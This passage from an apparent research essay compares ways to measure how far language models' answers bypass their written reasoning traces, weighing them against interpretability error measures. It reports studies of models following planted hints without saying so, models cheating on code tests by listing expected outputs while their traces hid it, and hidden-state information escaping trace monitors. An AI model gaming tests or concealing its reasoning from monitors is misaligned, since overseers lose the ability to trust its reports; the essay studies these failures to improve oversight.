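Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that the index can be near zero even when the model used the trace. Attention can copy information from the trace to other positions in an early layer, and patching the trace's positions in a later layer then has no effect. This makes the average over layers particularly hard to interpret. Suppose a 40-layer model read everything it needed from the trace in the first four layers. If its index were 1 in those layers and 0 afterwards, its average index would be 0.10 and its bypass 90 percent.

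Sathyanarayanan and colleagues don't always follow their own warning. In their prompts for ten questions from TruthfulQA, the "trace" contained no reasoning, only the sentence "Let's think step by step." The index was zero or almost zero in nearly every case, and they still take this to suggest that the answer was functionally independent of the reasoning.

The reasoning traces were lists of facts and sub-questions from StrategyQA and worked solutions to 20 arithmetic problems from GSM8K. The index therefore measured how models processed text supplied to them, not whether they used their own reasoning.

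If the code follows the paper's description, the patches could also bias the index in either direction. A transformer computes each hidden state only from the text up to that point, so the question's hidden states are the same with and without the trace. A control patch at those positions changes nothing, which makes D_control too small and the index too high. However, the run without the trace has the reference answer shortly after the question, where the other run has the trace. Patching by position may therefore replace the reasoning with the answer, which would make the trace look unnecessary.

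### The screening condition

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues compared runs with and without a trace. Jia and colleagues instead ask how much information the prompt adds about the answer once the trace is known. Their screening condition, I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, applies to the whole prompt, so testing it doesn't require a planted hint.

As noted earlier, a trace that fixes the answer meets this condition automatically. So does a trace that quotes the entire prompt. I(P; A | C) can never exceed H(P | C), the uncertainty about the prompt that remains once the trace is known, and quoting the whole prompt reduces that uncertainty to zero. The condition then holds even if the model ignored its trace and answered straight from the prompt, so finding out which text the model used requires an intervention.

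Jia and colleagues intervene by blocking attention. In one run, the answer tokens cannot attend to the prompt, and in another they cannot attend to the trace. To compare these runs with the normal one, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) ln(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the probability of answer *a* in the normal run and q(a) is its probability in the blocked run. *KL-DE* is the divergence when the researchers block the prompt, and it should be low if the trace contains everything relevant. *KL-Nec* is the divergence when they block the trace, and it should be high if the model needs the trace.

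Suppose the model normally gives B a probability of 0.90 and C 0.10, and blocking the prompt changes these to 0.70 and 0.30. KL-DE is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3), or about 0.12. This value includes the effect of losing the question and the answer options as well as the hint. A model that looked back at the options to find the right letter would therefore show some bypass, even though looking back for that purpose is not worrying.

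Both KL measures are also unreliable when a model is almost certain of its answer. The divergence then approaches −ln q, where *q* is the probability of that answer in the blocked run, so it depends almost entirely on how the model behaves with part of its attention blocked. In a model trained to repair code, Jia and colleagues found that KL-DE rose and fell with the model's uncertainty and did not seem to track how much the model relied on the prompt.

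They prefer a measure based on gradients. For each token, they calculate how strongly a tiny change in its embedding (the vector that represents the token at the model's input) would affect the loss on the answer. *Grad-DE* is the prompt's share of the total sensitivity over the prompt, trace and answer, and *Grad-Nec* is the trace's share.

Because these are sums over tokens, they depend on length. If 100 prompt tokens have a sensitivity of 2 each and 1,000 trace tokens have a sensitivity of 1 each, the prompt's share is 17 percent, ignoring the answer tokens. With 2,000 such trace tokens, the share falls to 9 percent, even though the answer is as sensitive to the prompt as before. A lower Grad-DE may therefore partly reflect a longer trace.

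### One pair of models

To check their measures, Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on GPQA questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four language models judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence. By this standard, 89.4 percent of Qwen3-8B's traces and 54.3 percent of the DeepSeek model's were faithful.

The entropy H(A | C), computed by a separate reference model, and both gradient measures ranked the two models in the same order as the judges. KL-Nec ranked them in the opposite order, since removing the trace changed the supposedly more faithful model's answers less than the other model's. This may be because the hint alone is enough to produce the answer, a weakness that also affects the filler test.

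All the differences were statistically significant, but the tests compared many examples from only two models. A measure unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of ranking two models correctly. The two gradient measures' successes are also not independent, because the prompt's share tends to fall when the trace's share rises.

Acknowledgment is also a questionable standard for a measure of bypass. If DeepSeek's traces carried part of the hint's influence without mentioning the hint, as traces in Zaman and Srivastava's study seem to have done, an accurate measure of bypass would not need to agree with the judges.

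### Training models to use the trace

Jia and colleagues also tried to reduce the bypass through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each task several times and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. They tested four changes to the training step:

- The *update mask* stops answer tokens from attending to the prompt while the training step recalculates their probabilities.
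- The *gradient mask* leaves that calculation alone but prevents training from directly strengthening attention from the answer to the prompt.
- *CoT Gradient* allows only the trace's positions to contribute directly to changes in the model's weights.
- *FACT* disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt and trains the model to cope with the disturbance.

In the first task, a small Gemma model solved arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses but rarely mentioned them. All four changes substantially raised the share of traces that mentioned the guess. CoT Gradient also made the model much more accurate when the guess was wrong.

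Jia and colleagues then altered the guess either in the prompt or in the trace and measured how far each change shifted the answer. They summarised the result as

(KL_trace − KL_prompt) / (KL_trace + KL_prompt)

where each term is the size of the shift. A value of −0.5 would mean that changing the prompt had three times the effect of changing the trace. With ordinary training, this value became increasingly negative. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, it stayed near or above zero.

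This is better evidence than the number of mentions, because any trace containing the guessed number counted as mentioning the guess, even if it only stated that number as its final result and never referred to the professor.

The second task rewarded models for repairing code to pass a set of visible tests. The models learned to cheat by listing the expected outputs instead of fixing the program. With ordinary training, their traces almost never revealed this. The models kept cheating under the other training methods, but CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT made the traces much more likely to contain the list, while the gradient mask did not. A language-model judge also found that traces from the first three methods revealed the cheating more often.

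Finally, Jia and colleagues trained a Qwen model on mathematics without hints and then tested it with wrong hints. Models trained with CoT Gradient and with ordinary training followed these hints at similar rates and were similarly accurate without them. But among responses that followed a hint, mentions of it became rarer over the course of ordinary training, while with CoT Gradient about 90 percent of traces eventually contained the hinted value.

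These changes seem to make models write more of their answer in the trace before giving it. This helps catch cheating when the model lists expected test outputs, because a reader can recognise that as cheating. It helps less with a multiple-choice hint, because the model can write the answer B in the trace without revealing why it chose B.

### The words or the hidden states

Blocking attention from the answer tokens to the prompt does not remove all of the prompt's influence. The model attends to the prompt as it processes the trace, so the hidden states at the trace's positions can contain information from the prompt that is not in the trace's text. This information can still reach the answer tokens when they attend to the trace.

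*MEMENTO* (2026) provides direct evidence that information bypassing the trace can affect accuracy. In the paper, models learn to summarise each block of their reasoning and then continue without access to the original block. Normally, the model keeps the internal vectors it computed for the summary while it could still see the block. When the researchers recomputed these vectors with the block hidden, accuracy fell by 15 percentage points even though the summary text was identical, so the original vectors had contained useful information that was missing from the text.

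Zaman and Srivastava found signs of something similar in hint tests. They decoded the outputs of attention layers into their most likely tokens while the model wrote traces that did not mention the hint. Hint-related tokens often appeared near the word "answer", after contrasts such as "however", and at the start of numbered steps. Information about the hint was therefore present where a reader would see only ordinary reasoning, although this doesn't prove that the final answer used it.

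Suppose the hidden state at the word "orbit" in the seasons trace also represents the professor's choice of B, and the model uses that hidden state to produce its final answer. Blocking attention from the answer to the prompt would leave the hidden state in place, so the model would still answer B and the influence would not appear to bypass the trace. But if researchers kept the words of the trace and deleted the professor's line from the prompt, the model would recompute the hidden state without that line and might answer C. The same influence would then count as direct, because it did not depend on the words.

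The measures differ in which of these they treat as the trace:

| Measure | What researchers change | What counts as the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Zaman and Srivastava's direct and indirect effects | The text of the prompt or trace | Words |
| Sathyanarayanan and colleagues' CoT Mediation Index | Hidden states at the trace's positions | Hidden states |
| Jia and colleagues' KL-DE | Attention from the answer to the prompt | Hidden states |
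| Jia and colleagues' gradient shares | Token embeddings, by a tiny amount | Words |
| Jia and colleagues' altered guesses | The guess in the prompt or trace | Words |

The gradient shares belong with the text swaps because the words of the trace stay fixed. A change to a prompt token's embedding can still affect the answer through the hidden states at the trace's positions. Grad-DE attributes that influence to the prompt, while KL-DE attributes it to the trace, so the two measures can disagree about the same run even if both work perfectly.

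Studies of other tasks also differ in this way. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) patched in hidden states from a different problem while models solved problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". This could change the final answer when they patched the trace's positions, but not when they patched the prompt's. They tentatively conclude that the traces are faithful.

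The patches alone wouldn't show that the words matter, but there is other evidence. Across nine models, simple classifiers applied to the hidden states identified the value of A with at most 26 percent accuracy before the trace began, and 93 to 100 percent once it was under way. The models apparently hadn't worked out the answer in advance, at least not in a form these classifiers could detect.

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had models write an intermediate structure, such as a checklist or a step-by-step record of a program's variables, that fully determined the correct final answer. They then edited the text of an entry and had the model answer again. On the programming task, the largest Qwen model's answers agreed with its own records 74 percent of the time but with the edited records only 17 percent of the time.

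Some of these failures may be mistakes in calculating the new answer, since the problem largely disappeared when an external tool did the calculation. The tasks also differ from Kudo and colleagues' arithmetic, so the choice between words and hidden states may not explain the contrast. But people who read or correct a trace see only its words. A low bypass share in a test of hidden states may falsely reassure them, because some of the influence counted as passing through the trace may not be in the text.

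## Candidate units for a common scale

Researchers report the influence that bypasses a trace as a change in probability, a divergence or a share of gradients. They mostly report a replacement model's errors as a share of the influence in a graph. Comparing the two requires a unit that can express both. Some candidate units apply to a single answer, while others describe a model's average performance or its architecture.

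### Influence by position and kind

An attribution graph already contains much of the information a bypass measure needs. In a graph for the answer "B" at the end of the seasons trace, all influence starts at an input token or an error node, and each of these has a position in either the prompt or the trace. The influence can therefore be sorted into four groups by type of source and location. The following table is a constructed example with invented numbers, not a published metric.

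| Where the influence starts | Prompt positions | Trace positions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Error nodes | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

If the bypass share is all the influence that starts at a prompt position, it is 0.40 here, almost the same as the error share of 0.39. But the two residuals overlap by only 0.15, which can't be calculated from the two totals. The totals would be the same if all the errors were at trace positions, with no overlap, or at prompt positions, with an overlap of 0.39. The influence in neither residual, which starts at the words of the trace and passes only through features, is 0.36 in the table, but the totals alone would allow anything from 0.21 to 0.60.

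The bypass share is also uncertain. A model cannot attend to later text, so an error node at a prompt position contains only information from the prompt. An error node at a trace position may contain information from both the prompt and the trace, and, as Ameisen and colleagues point out, error nodes have no input edges to show its source. If all of the 0.24 came from the prompt, the bypass share would be 0.64. A better transcoder could therefore lower the error share and raise the bypass share without any change in the original model.

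Researchers could probably narrow this range, because the original model computes the missing output from the text. Gradients through the model's MLP layers would give a local estimate of how much each error node depends on each token. The gradient share that Jia and colleagues call Grad-DE does something similar for the whole model, without a separate category for errors.

The graph has the advantage of separating the words of the trace from the hidden states behind them. If features at the word "orbit" represent the professor's choice of B, the graph counts their influence under the prompt, whereas an attention block counts it under the trace. Researchers could also calculate the attention-block figure from the graph by leaving out paths that start in the prompt but pass through features at trace positions. If those paths carried 0.10 of the influence in the table, the bypass share would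 fall from 0.40 to 0.30.

Both shares have to come from one graph, with the same text, output and rule for inputs that cancel out. The shares may differ depending on whether the output is the score of B alone or its lead over C. A bigger problem is that all four cells leave out any influence that works through the frozen attention patterns. The table also covers the whole prompt, including the question and the options, in a single run, so it doesn't give the effect of adding the hint, which requires comparing runs with and without it.

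### Divergence from the full output

A researcher can also remove everything that an account leaves out and measure how much the answer probabilities change. This means blocking attention from the answer to the prompt for the trace, and running the model without the error terms for the replacement model.

Suppose the model normally gives B a probability of 0.9. Blocking the prompt lowers this to 0.6, and so does removing the error terms in a separate run. If the other options keep their relative probabilities, the KL divergence is the same for both accounts:

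0.9 ln(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / 0.4) ≈ 0.23

The unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. Swapping the two distributions in the formula would give 0.31 nats instead, so both calculations need to use the same order.

The two losses do not add up directly. If removing both the prompt and the error terms lowered B to 0.3, the divergence would be 0.79 nats, above the sum of 0.45. If B stayed at 0.6, the divergence would still be 0.23 nats. The joint run is worth doing because the second result would suggest that the two accounts leave out much of the same thing.

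The divergence also depends on how researchers remove the unexplained part. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) splits the weights of a small language model, rather than its activations, into about 10,000 simple parts, of which only about 205 are needed for an average token. If the others are irrelevant to that token, removing any combination of them should barely change the output. But when the researchers searched for a damaging combination, the divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320.

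Bushnaq and colleagues do not think an explanation has to hold under every such search, because a search can exploit random interference between unused parts. Researchers face a similar question with error terms, which they could set to zero, to an average value or to random values. Each choice may give a different divergence for the same replacement model.

### Percentages and baselines

Researchers often convert losses into percentages by comparing them with a baseline. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, reports how much of the next-token loss a reconstruction recovers, compared with setting the activations to zero:

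loss recovered = (L_zero − L_reconstruction) / (L_zero − L_original)

Each L is the model's average loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. For a divergence, the equivalent score is 1 − D_account / D_baseline. This score depends heavily on how bad the baseline is. The table below gives the score for the same loss of 0.23 nats.

| Probability of B in the baseline run | Divergence of the baseline | Score of the account |
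|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.82 nats | 94% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 nats | 76% |
| 0.50 | 0.37 nats | 39% |
| 0.70 | 0.12 nats | −95% |

The last score is negative because the baseline run is closer to the original than the account is.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4 and used its reconstruction in place of the residual stream at one layer. It scored 98.2 percent against a baseline in which the residual stream is set to zero. But Gao and colleagues point out that this baseline has a very high loss, so even a reconstruction that explains the model's behaviour very poorly can score well.

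Zeroing the output of a single MLP layer does less damage, so the same kind of score would be stricter there. For a trace, a natural baseline might be a run with neither the prompt nor the trace. The percentages for the two accounts would be comparable only if both used the same baseline, such as equal probability for every option.

Near-certain answers distort even the raw divergence. The fall from 0.9 to 0.6 divides the odds of B by six. If B starts at 0.999, the same division lowers it only to 0.994, and the divergence is 0.003 nats instead of 0.23. The model may often be this certain when a trace ends by stating its answer. Both accounts could then look almost complete, even though removing the unexplained part reduced the odds of B by the same factor. The change in log-odds is about 1.8 in both cases, so it may be a better unit for multiple-choice questions.

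### Equivalent training compute

It is hard to judge whether a loss of 0.3 nats is large, so Gao and colleagues suggested translating losses into training compute. When GPT-4 used the autoencoder's reconstruction, its next-token loss matched that of a language model trained with an estimated 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The autoencoder therefore missed 90 percent by this measure, compared with 1.8 percent by the other.

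Bushnaq and colleagues later applied this unit to a description of nearly a whole model. They compared the description's loss with the original model's loss at earlier points in training.

| What the researchers kept | Loss in nats per token | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts, on every token | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| The important parts and random fractions of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
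| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Loss improves slowly late in training, so small errors near the original model's loss lower the percentage sharply. The first 0.01 nats of error lower it by almost 18 percentage points, while the last 0.08 lower it by fewer than 4. The percentage also depends on how efficiently the original model used its training compute. If most of a model's training brought only tiny improvements, even a small error would lower its percentage a lot. Bushnaq and colleagues give a similar warning about comparing models. They also note that researchers rarely report this measure, and the only other example they know of is Gao and colleagues' autoencoder.

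Unlike error nodes, this unit can include mistakes in the feature labels. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained a transcoder for one MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. With the transcoder in place, the model's loss matched that of a version trained on only 25 percent of the data. They then had one language model write a description of each feature and another use the descriptions to predict how active each feature would be on new text.

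With these predictions in place of the real activations, the loss matched that of a version trained on roughly 10 to 15 percent of the data, which was about as bad as setting the layer's output to zero. The percentages are approximate because the loss did not fall steadily over training. The descriptions were too vague about when a feature should be inactive. The transcoder had 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time, so even if the predictions were right about 99 percent of the inactive features, they would switch on more than 300 by mistake. They were actually right about around 80 percent, although Paulo and Belrose adjusted the predictions afterwards to remove most of the excess.

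A single reasoning trace cannot have a score of this kind, because it is not a model and does not predict ordinary text. Researchers could build a similar score for a model's use of traces in general. They would stop the answers from attending to the prompts, measure the average loss on the answers, and look for an earlier version of the model with the same loss. But early versions may answer badly for reasons unrelated to traces. Reasoning models are also trained further after pretraining, so a matching loss would not mean the same thing as it does for ordinary text.

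### Bits of description and surprise

Both accounts can score better by including everything, whether every neuron or the whole prompt. Measures of *description length* discourage this by penalizing every bit of information in the explanation.

The Alignment Research Center, or ARC, is a research organisation that studies mathematical explanations of neural networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes the following total:

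total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the arbitrary choices in the explanation, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour remains given the explanation. Both are in bits, so an explanation is worth having if it removes more surprise about the behaviour than its arbitrary choices add.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of its eight true-or-false inputs. Without an explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin toss, for a total of 256 bits. Stating that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, which reduces the remaining surprise to 256 log₂(1 / 0.75) bits and the total to about 107 bits.

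The full explanation is that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other, so for any input, one of them outputs TRUE. Stating this takes 1 bit for the last gate, 15 for the pattern of NOT gates and 7 for the pattern of AND and OR gates. The explanation leaves no surprise, so the total is 23 bits.

Bits can at least measure the length of both accounts. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, specifying which 235 of the 30 million features are active on one token would take about 4,300 bits, not counting how active each feature is. Text takes far fewer bits per token. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied has an average loss of 2.71 nats, or 3.9 bits, per token, so a compression scheme based on it could store a 1,000-token trace in about 3,900 bits, if the trace was as predictable as the text in their tests. Being shorter does not make the trace a better explanation, because the features describe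 the model's internal activity and the trace may not.

When applied to one answer, surprise accounting can give the odd result that no trace is worth having, however faithful it is. With four equally likely options, an unexplained answer has a surprise of only 2 bits, and even a very short trace takes more bits than that to describe.

Surprise accounting suits general statements about a model better than explanations of single answers, because an explanation saves more bits than it takes to state only if it covers many answers. Suppose a model picks the professor's option on 900 of 1,000 questions with four options each. Without an explanation, the total surprise is 2,000 bits. Knowing that the model picks the professor's option 90 percent of the time reduces this to about 630 bits, plus perhaps 50 to state the rule. A thousand reasoning traces of 100 tokens each would take about 390,000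 bits to state.

Even for replacement models, it is unclear what the explanation should describe. Feature-based methods are meant to give short descriptions of a model's activations, while Bushnaq and colleagues look for short descriptions of the weights it uses on each input. They acknowledge that they really want a short description of the computation and have no principled measure of how simple one of their parts is. ARC's post gives no total for a language model. According to a summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*, the team has since moved to theoretical work on simpler models, such as randomly initialised networks.

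### The longest computation without text

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure how long a chain of reasoning a model could carry out without writing anything down. They break the model's calculations into simple operations, most of which take two numbers. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of these operations between interpretable points, such as the tokens of a trace.

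Operations that can happen at the same time do not add to the depth. For example, adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because a computer can add two pairs at once and then add the results. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a small network with two hidden layers of four neurons each, which has a depth of 9. Finding a large model's minimum depth is usually impractical, so they calculate upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, these bounds range from 4,490 for the smallest model they examined to 11,662 for the largest.

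Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the length of the residual stream vector, S is the number of tokens in the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a text of 32,768 tokens, a model with 36 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers has a depth of 36 × (48 + 15 + 17) = 2,880. Sheffield and colleagues allow a wider range of basic operations than Brown-Cohen and colleagues do, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

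Doubling the length of the text adds only 36 to this depth, but if the model passed vectors instead of words from one step to the next, 1,000 steps would multiply the depth by about 1,000. The unit is therefore good for detecting this kind of change in architecture.

The result also depends on which points count as interpretable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives two depths for a Google model that repeatedly revises a block of text. The depth is 1.1 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if the information passed between revisions counts as interpretable, and 28.6 times if it doesn't.

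Sheffield and colleagues propose a stricter rule to reduce such disagreements. Roughly, a point counts as interpretable if the model learned to produce human-understandable material there during pretraining, and if developers have not since added new kinds of output or changed the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data. Developers can apply this rule before they train a model. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not change a point's classification, even if it makes the trace illegible.

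A single trace therefore has no score in this unit either. A copy of a model that mentions every hint has the same depth as a copy that hides them all. A low depth doesn't limit the bypass share, because copying the letter B from the professor's line to the answer may take only a few layers.

The unit also does not measure the residual of a replacement model. Even if a researcher counted every transcoder feature as interpretable, the longest uninterpretable path could avoid the features by running through the attention layers and the error terms, no matter how small the errors were.

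Depth is also an imperfect guide to how much hidden reasoning a model can do. Sheffield and colleagues attribute the high depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, to a flaw in their definition, because that depth comes from long chains of very small calculations. They report that traces from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are substantially less useful for monitoring than those of earlier OpenAI models. They consider greater depth a possible cause, but OpenAI's chief scientist has said the depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

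### Why acknowledgment rates do not convert

A hint-acknowledgment rate counts cases, so converting it into a share of influence requires a weight for each case. Suppose a hint changes 100 answers and the traces acknowledge it in 60 of them. If the hint raised the probability of its option by an average of 0.9 in the 40 unacknowledged cases and 0.3 in the 60 acknowledged cases, the unacknowledged cases account for 36 / 54, or 67 percent, of the total effect. If the averages were swapped, they would account for 12 / 66, or 18 percent, although the acknowledgment rate would still be 60 percent.

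To calculate these weights, researchers would need the probability of the hinted option with and without the hint, averaged over many traces for each question. They would also need to include cases in which the hint had an effect but did not change the answer. The usual procedure drops those cases, so published rates are not enough for the conversion.

The weighted rate would still cover only the influence that the researchers planted. An attribution graph's error share covers all the influence in the graph, but it cannot be used to identify which influences the errors contain.

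A hint that the trace doesn't mention can still work through the trace, so weighting also doesn't establish that the hint bypassed it. The hint's effect could therefore appear under the prompt, the trace or both in the table of influence by position. The table records only where influence starts, not what the words mean, so it can't show whether the trace mentions the professor.

Converting in the other direction may be more practical. For each answer that a hint changed, a judge could check the attribution graph for a path from the hint to the answer. The share of graphs with such a path would have the same denominator as the hint-acknowledgment rate. However, the judge might need graphs for several tokens of the trace, not just the final answer, and could miss a hint that worked through frozen attention patterns. The rate would also depend on pruning and feature labels, much as an acknowledgment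 rate depends on the classifier.

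## Whether the two residuals are the same kind of thing

The bypass share of a trace and the error share of a replacement model are both shares of influence, but they could still be different kinds of quantity, as energy and torque are. Physicists can express both energy and torque in newton-metres, but adding an energy to a torque is meaningless.

### The case for one notion

Both accounts consist of intermediate variables, which come between the prompt and the answer. In a trace, the variables are the words. In a replacement model, they are the activations of the features. For either set, researchers can choose an effect, such as the effect of the professor's line on the probability of B, and calculate how much of it the variables fail to carry:

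residual = change that remains with the variables held fixed / whole change

The same formula gives a residual for words and for features. In the earlier seasons example, the probability of B fell by 0.80, from 0.90 to 0.10, and it still fell by 0.50 when the words of the hinted trace stayed in place. The trace's residual is therefore 0.50 / 0.80, or 62.5 percent, the higher of the two bypass shares calculated there. Now suppose researchers change both the prompt and the trace to their unhinted versions but hold every feature at its activation from the hinted run, and the probability of B falls only to 0.70. The features' residual is then 0.20 / 0.80, or 25 percent.

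Researchers already use this idea informally. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) claims that prompting models to think out loud increases the proportion of relevant computation that happens in natural language. That claim only makes sense if there is a total amount of relevant computation, part of which happens in natural language.

A similar idea is common in research on *circuits*, which are small sets of a model's components and connections that researchers select to explain how it does a task. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) counts a circuit as faithful if researchers can disable every connection outside it without changing the model's performance on the task. The paper compares two methods of finding circuits. Both found mostly the same components as earlier work, but one method's circuits were less faithful. An explanation can apparently include nearly all the right parts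 and still not reproduce the behavior it is meant to explain.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a matching pair of tests for explanations that highlight parts of the input. Researchers remove the highlighted parts, or keep only those parts, and measure how much the output changes. So the same question has already proved useful for inputs, components and, in the mediation studies, traces.

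### A trace the model uses and a copy it doesn't

The formula does not account for a difference between the two sets of variables: the words of a trace are part of the model's own computation, while the features belong to a separate network. Levy and colleagues call the words an externalised state, which contains what later steps need, as distinct from a log, which records what earlier steps did. A state therefore need not reveal the computation behind it, as in the earlier Catalan numbers example, and they conclude that it is necessarily partial.

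A trace can therefore produce an effect without explaining it. Suppose the probability of B stayed at 0.90 when the professor's line was deleted but the trace was kept. The trace's residual would be zero, because its words would be enough to produce the whole effect. But a reader still wouldn't know why the professor's opinion led the model to write about the Earth's orbit instead of the tilt of its axis. Each word came from a pass through the whole network, and those passes would be as hard to understand as before.

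In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction between causal and faithful traces. A trace is causal if changing or removing its steps would change the answer. It is faithful only if it also accurately describes the relevant internal computation. They consider a causal trace better than one that has no effect, since the reader at least sees something that contributed to the answer.

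A replacement model can fail in the opposite way, by describing in detail a computation that the original model doesn't perform. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting, where many different algorithms put a list in the same order. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that researchers who treat matching outputs as evidence of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, an assumption that Olah's sorting example contradicts.

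These differences are serious, but they affect what a low residual means more than whether researchers can define one. Features are also not entirely outside the original model. Each feature writes in a particular direction in the residual stream, and researchers can push the original model's activity in that direction. They did this when they replaced Texas with California and the model answered "Sacramento".

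In both cases, the residual therefore measures how much of an effect the words or features fail to carry, not how much of the computation is unexplained. If a trace has a residual of 10 percent, its words carry 90 percent of the effect, but it remains unclear how the model chose and used them. For a replacement model with the same residual, the features carry 90 percent of the effect in the patched model, but it remains unclear whether the original model works that way.

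### Errors over several tokens

Researchers could try to explain how the model produced a trace by drawing an attribution graph for each token and connecting the graphs, but each graph has its own errors.

Suppose that the fifth token of a trace depends only on the fourth, the fourth only on the third, and so on back to the prompt. Each graph has a replacement score of 0.61, as in the published example. If the errors at different tokens are independent, the share of paths from the prompt to the fifth token that are free of error is

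0.61 × 0.61 × 0.61 × 0.61 × 0.61 ≈ 0.08

The error share is 39 percent for a single token and 92 percent for a chain of five. A published error share covers one token, while a bypass share usually covers a whole trace, which may be thousands of tokens long. Comparing the two directly would make the replacement model look far better at explaining a trace than it is.

A real trace probably wouldn't score this low, because its tokens also depend directly on the prompt. If half of the explained influence on each token after the first came directly from the prompt and half from the previous token, each score would be 0.305 plus 0.305 times the previous token's score. The fifth token would then score about 0.44, and later tokens would score only slightly lower.

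Researchers can also avoid the accumulation by taking each token as given and starting the count again from the next one. They can read which token the model wrote even if they can't explain how the model produced it. Attribution graphs already do this by treating the earlier tokens of the trace as inputs.

Each restart, however, leaves the choice of the previous token unexplained. For example, a graph that starts after the word "ellipse" in the seasons trace could have an excellent score without showing how the professor's opinion led to that word.

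Researchers may not need to connect every token, however. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* estimates how much each step of a mathematical solution changed the probability of the final answer. The researchers had small Qwen3 models continue from each step 50 times and counted how often they reached the same answer as the original run. They called a step consequential if it very likely changed this probability by more than 10 percentage points. Such steps were relatively rare, so researchers could draw graphs only for them and take the rest of the text as given. This would shorten the chain, although a single step can still contain many tokens.

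### What words mean and what they do

Even if a trace carries the whole effect, its words may not work the way a reader expects. Levy and colleagues suggest that when a model writes that it needs to reconsider its approach, the sentence might be a code for something else. The sentence could then have a large effect on the answer that a reader would completely misunderstand.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* gives a milder example from a geometry problem. One sentence in the model's reasoning suggested an error in the problem setup, and a later one suggested an error in a point's coordinates. The two sentences look about equally important, but the first had no effect on the probability of the final answer, while the second raised it from about 52 to 94 percent. Language models were much worse at identifying consequential steps from the text than the measurement noise would have allowed.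 Additional training helped a lot when the final answer was wrong but much less when it was right.

This is good evidence that readers can't reliably judge a step's effect from its wording, but it isn't evidence of a hidden code. The second sentence led the model to find a sign error in that point's coordinates, as a reader would expect.

Barez and colleagues give examples in which a model's words don't match its computation. In one, the model writes that the hypotenuse of a right triangle is 16, then uses the correct length of 13 in the next step without mentioning the mistake. A reader who followed the written steps would get the wrong perimeter. In another, attribution graphs showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining something like a lookup table with other features for addition, but when asked how it got the answer, it described the carrying method taught at school. This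 example is weaker evidence about traces because the model gave the explanation after its answer and so could not have used it to reach the answer.

Barez and colleagues attribute such failures to the structure of transformers, which process information along many paths at once. They argue that a trace can describe at most one of these paths, so it is selective and often loses information about the computation. Zaman and Srivastava share almost the same premise but reach a more favourable conclusion about traces.

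The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that an incomplete trace can give enough insight for a particular task, and they don't require a trace to match the internal computation one to one. The papers mainly disagree about whether leaving out a relevant cause makes a trace unfaithful. Barez and colleagues hold that it does, because they define faithfulness to include disclosing all the relevant causes. Zaman and Srivastava treat the omission as a separate fault.

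Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information by definition, and a determined researcher can always find an input on which it fails. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or group of inputs, and whether that is enough for its intended use. By this standard, the seasons trace might be faithful enough for predicting the answer, but not for determining whether the model gave in to authority.

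A graded scale still needs a rule for what the grade measures. If a trace carries 90 percent of an effect but readers misunderstand half of what it does, a single grade would combine two separate problems. It seems better to keep them apart and use the residual only for the part of the effect that the words don't carry.

The same separation applies to replacement models, since error nodes don't measure mistakes in the feature labels. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against using human judgement to test faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would not need the explanation. Their warning applies as much to judging a feature's label by how convincing it is as to judging a trace that way. Neither residual measures the gap between meaning and function, so that gap is not a reason to think that the two residuals differ in kind.

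### A small share can matter most

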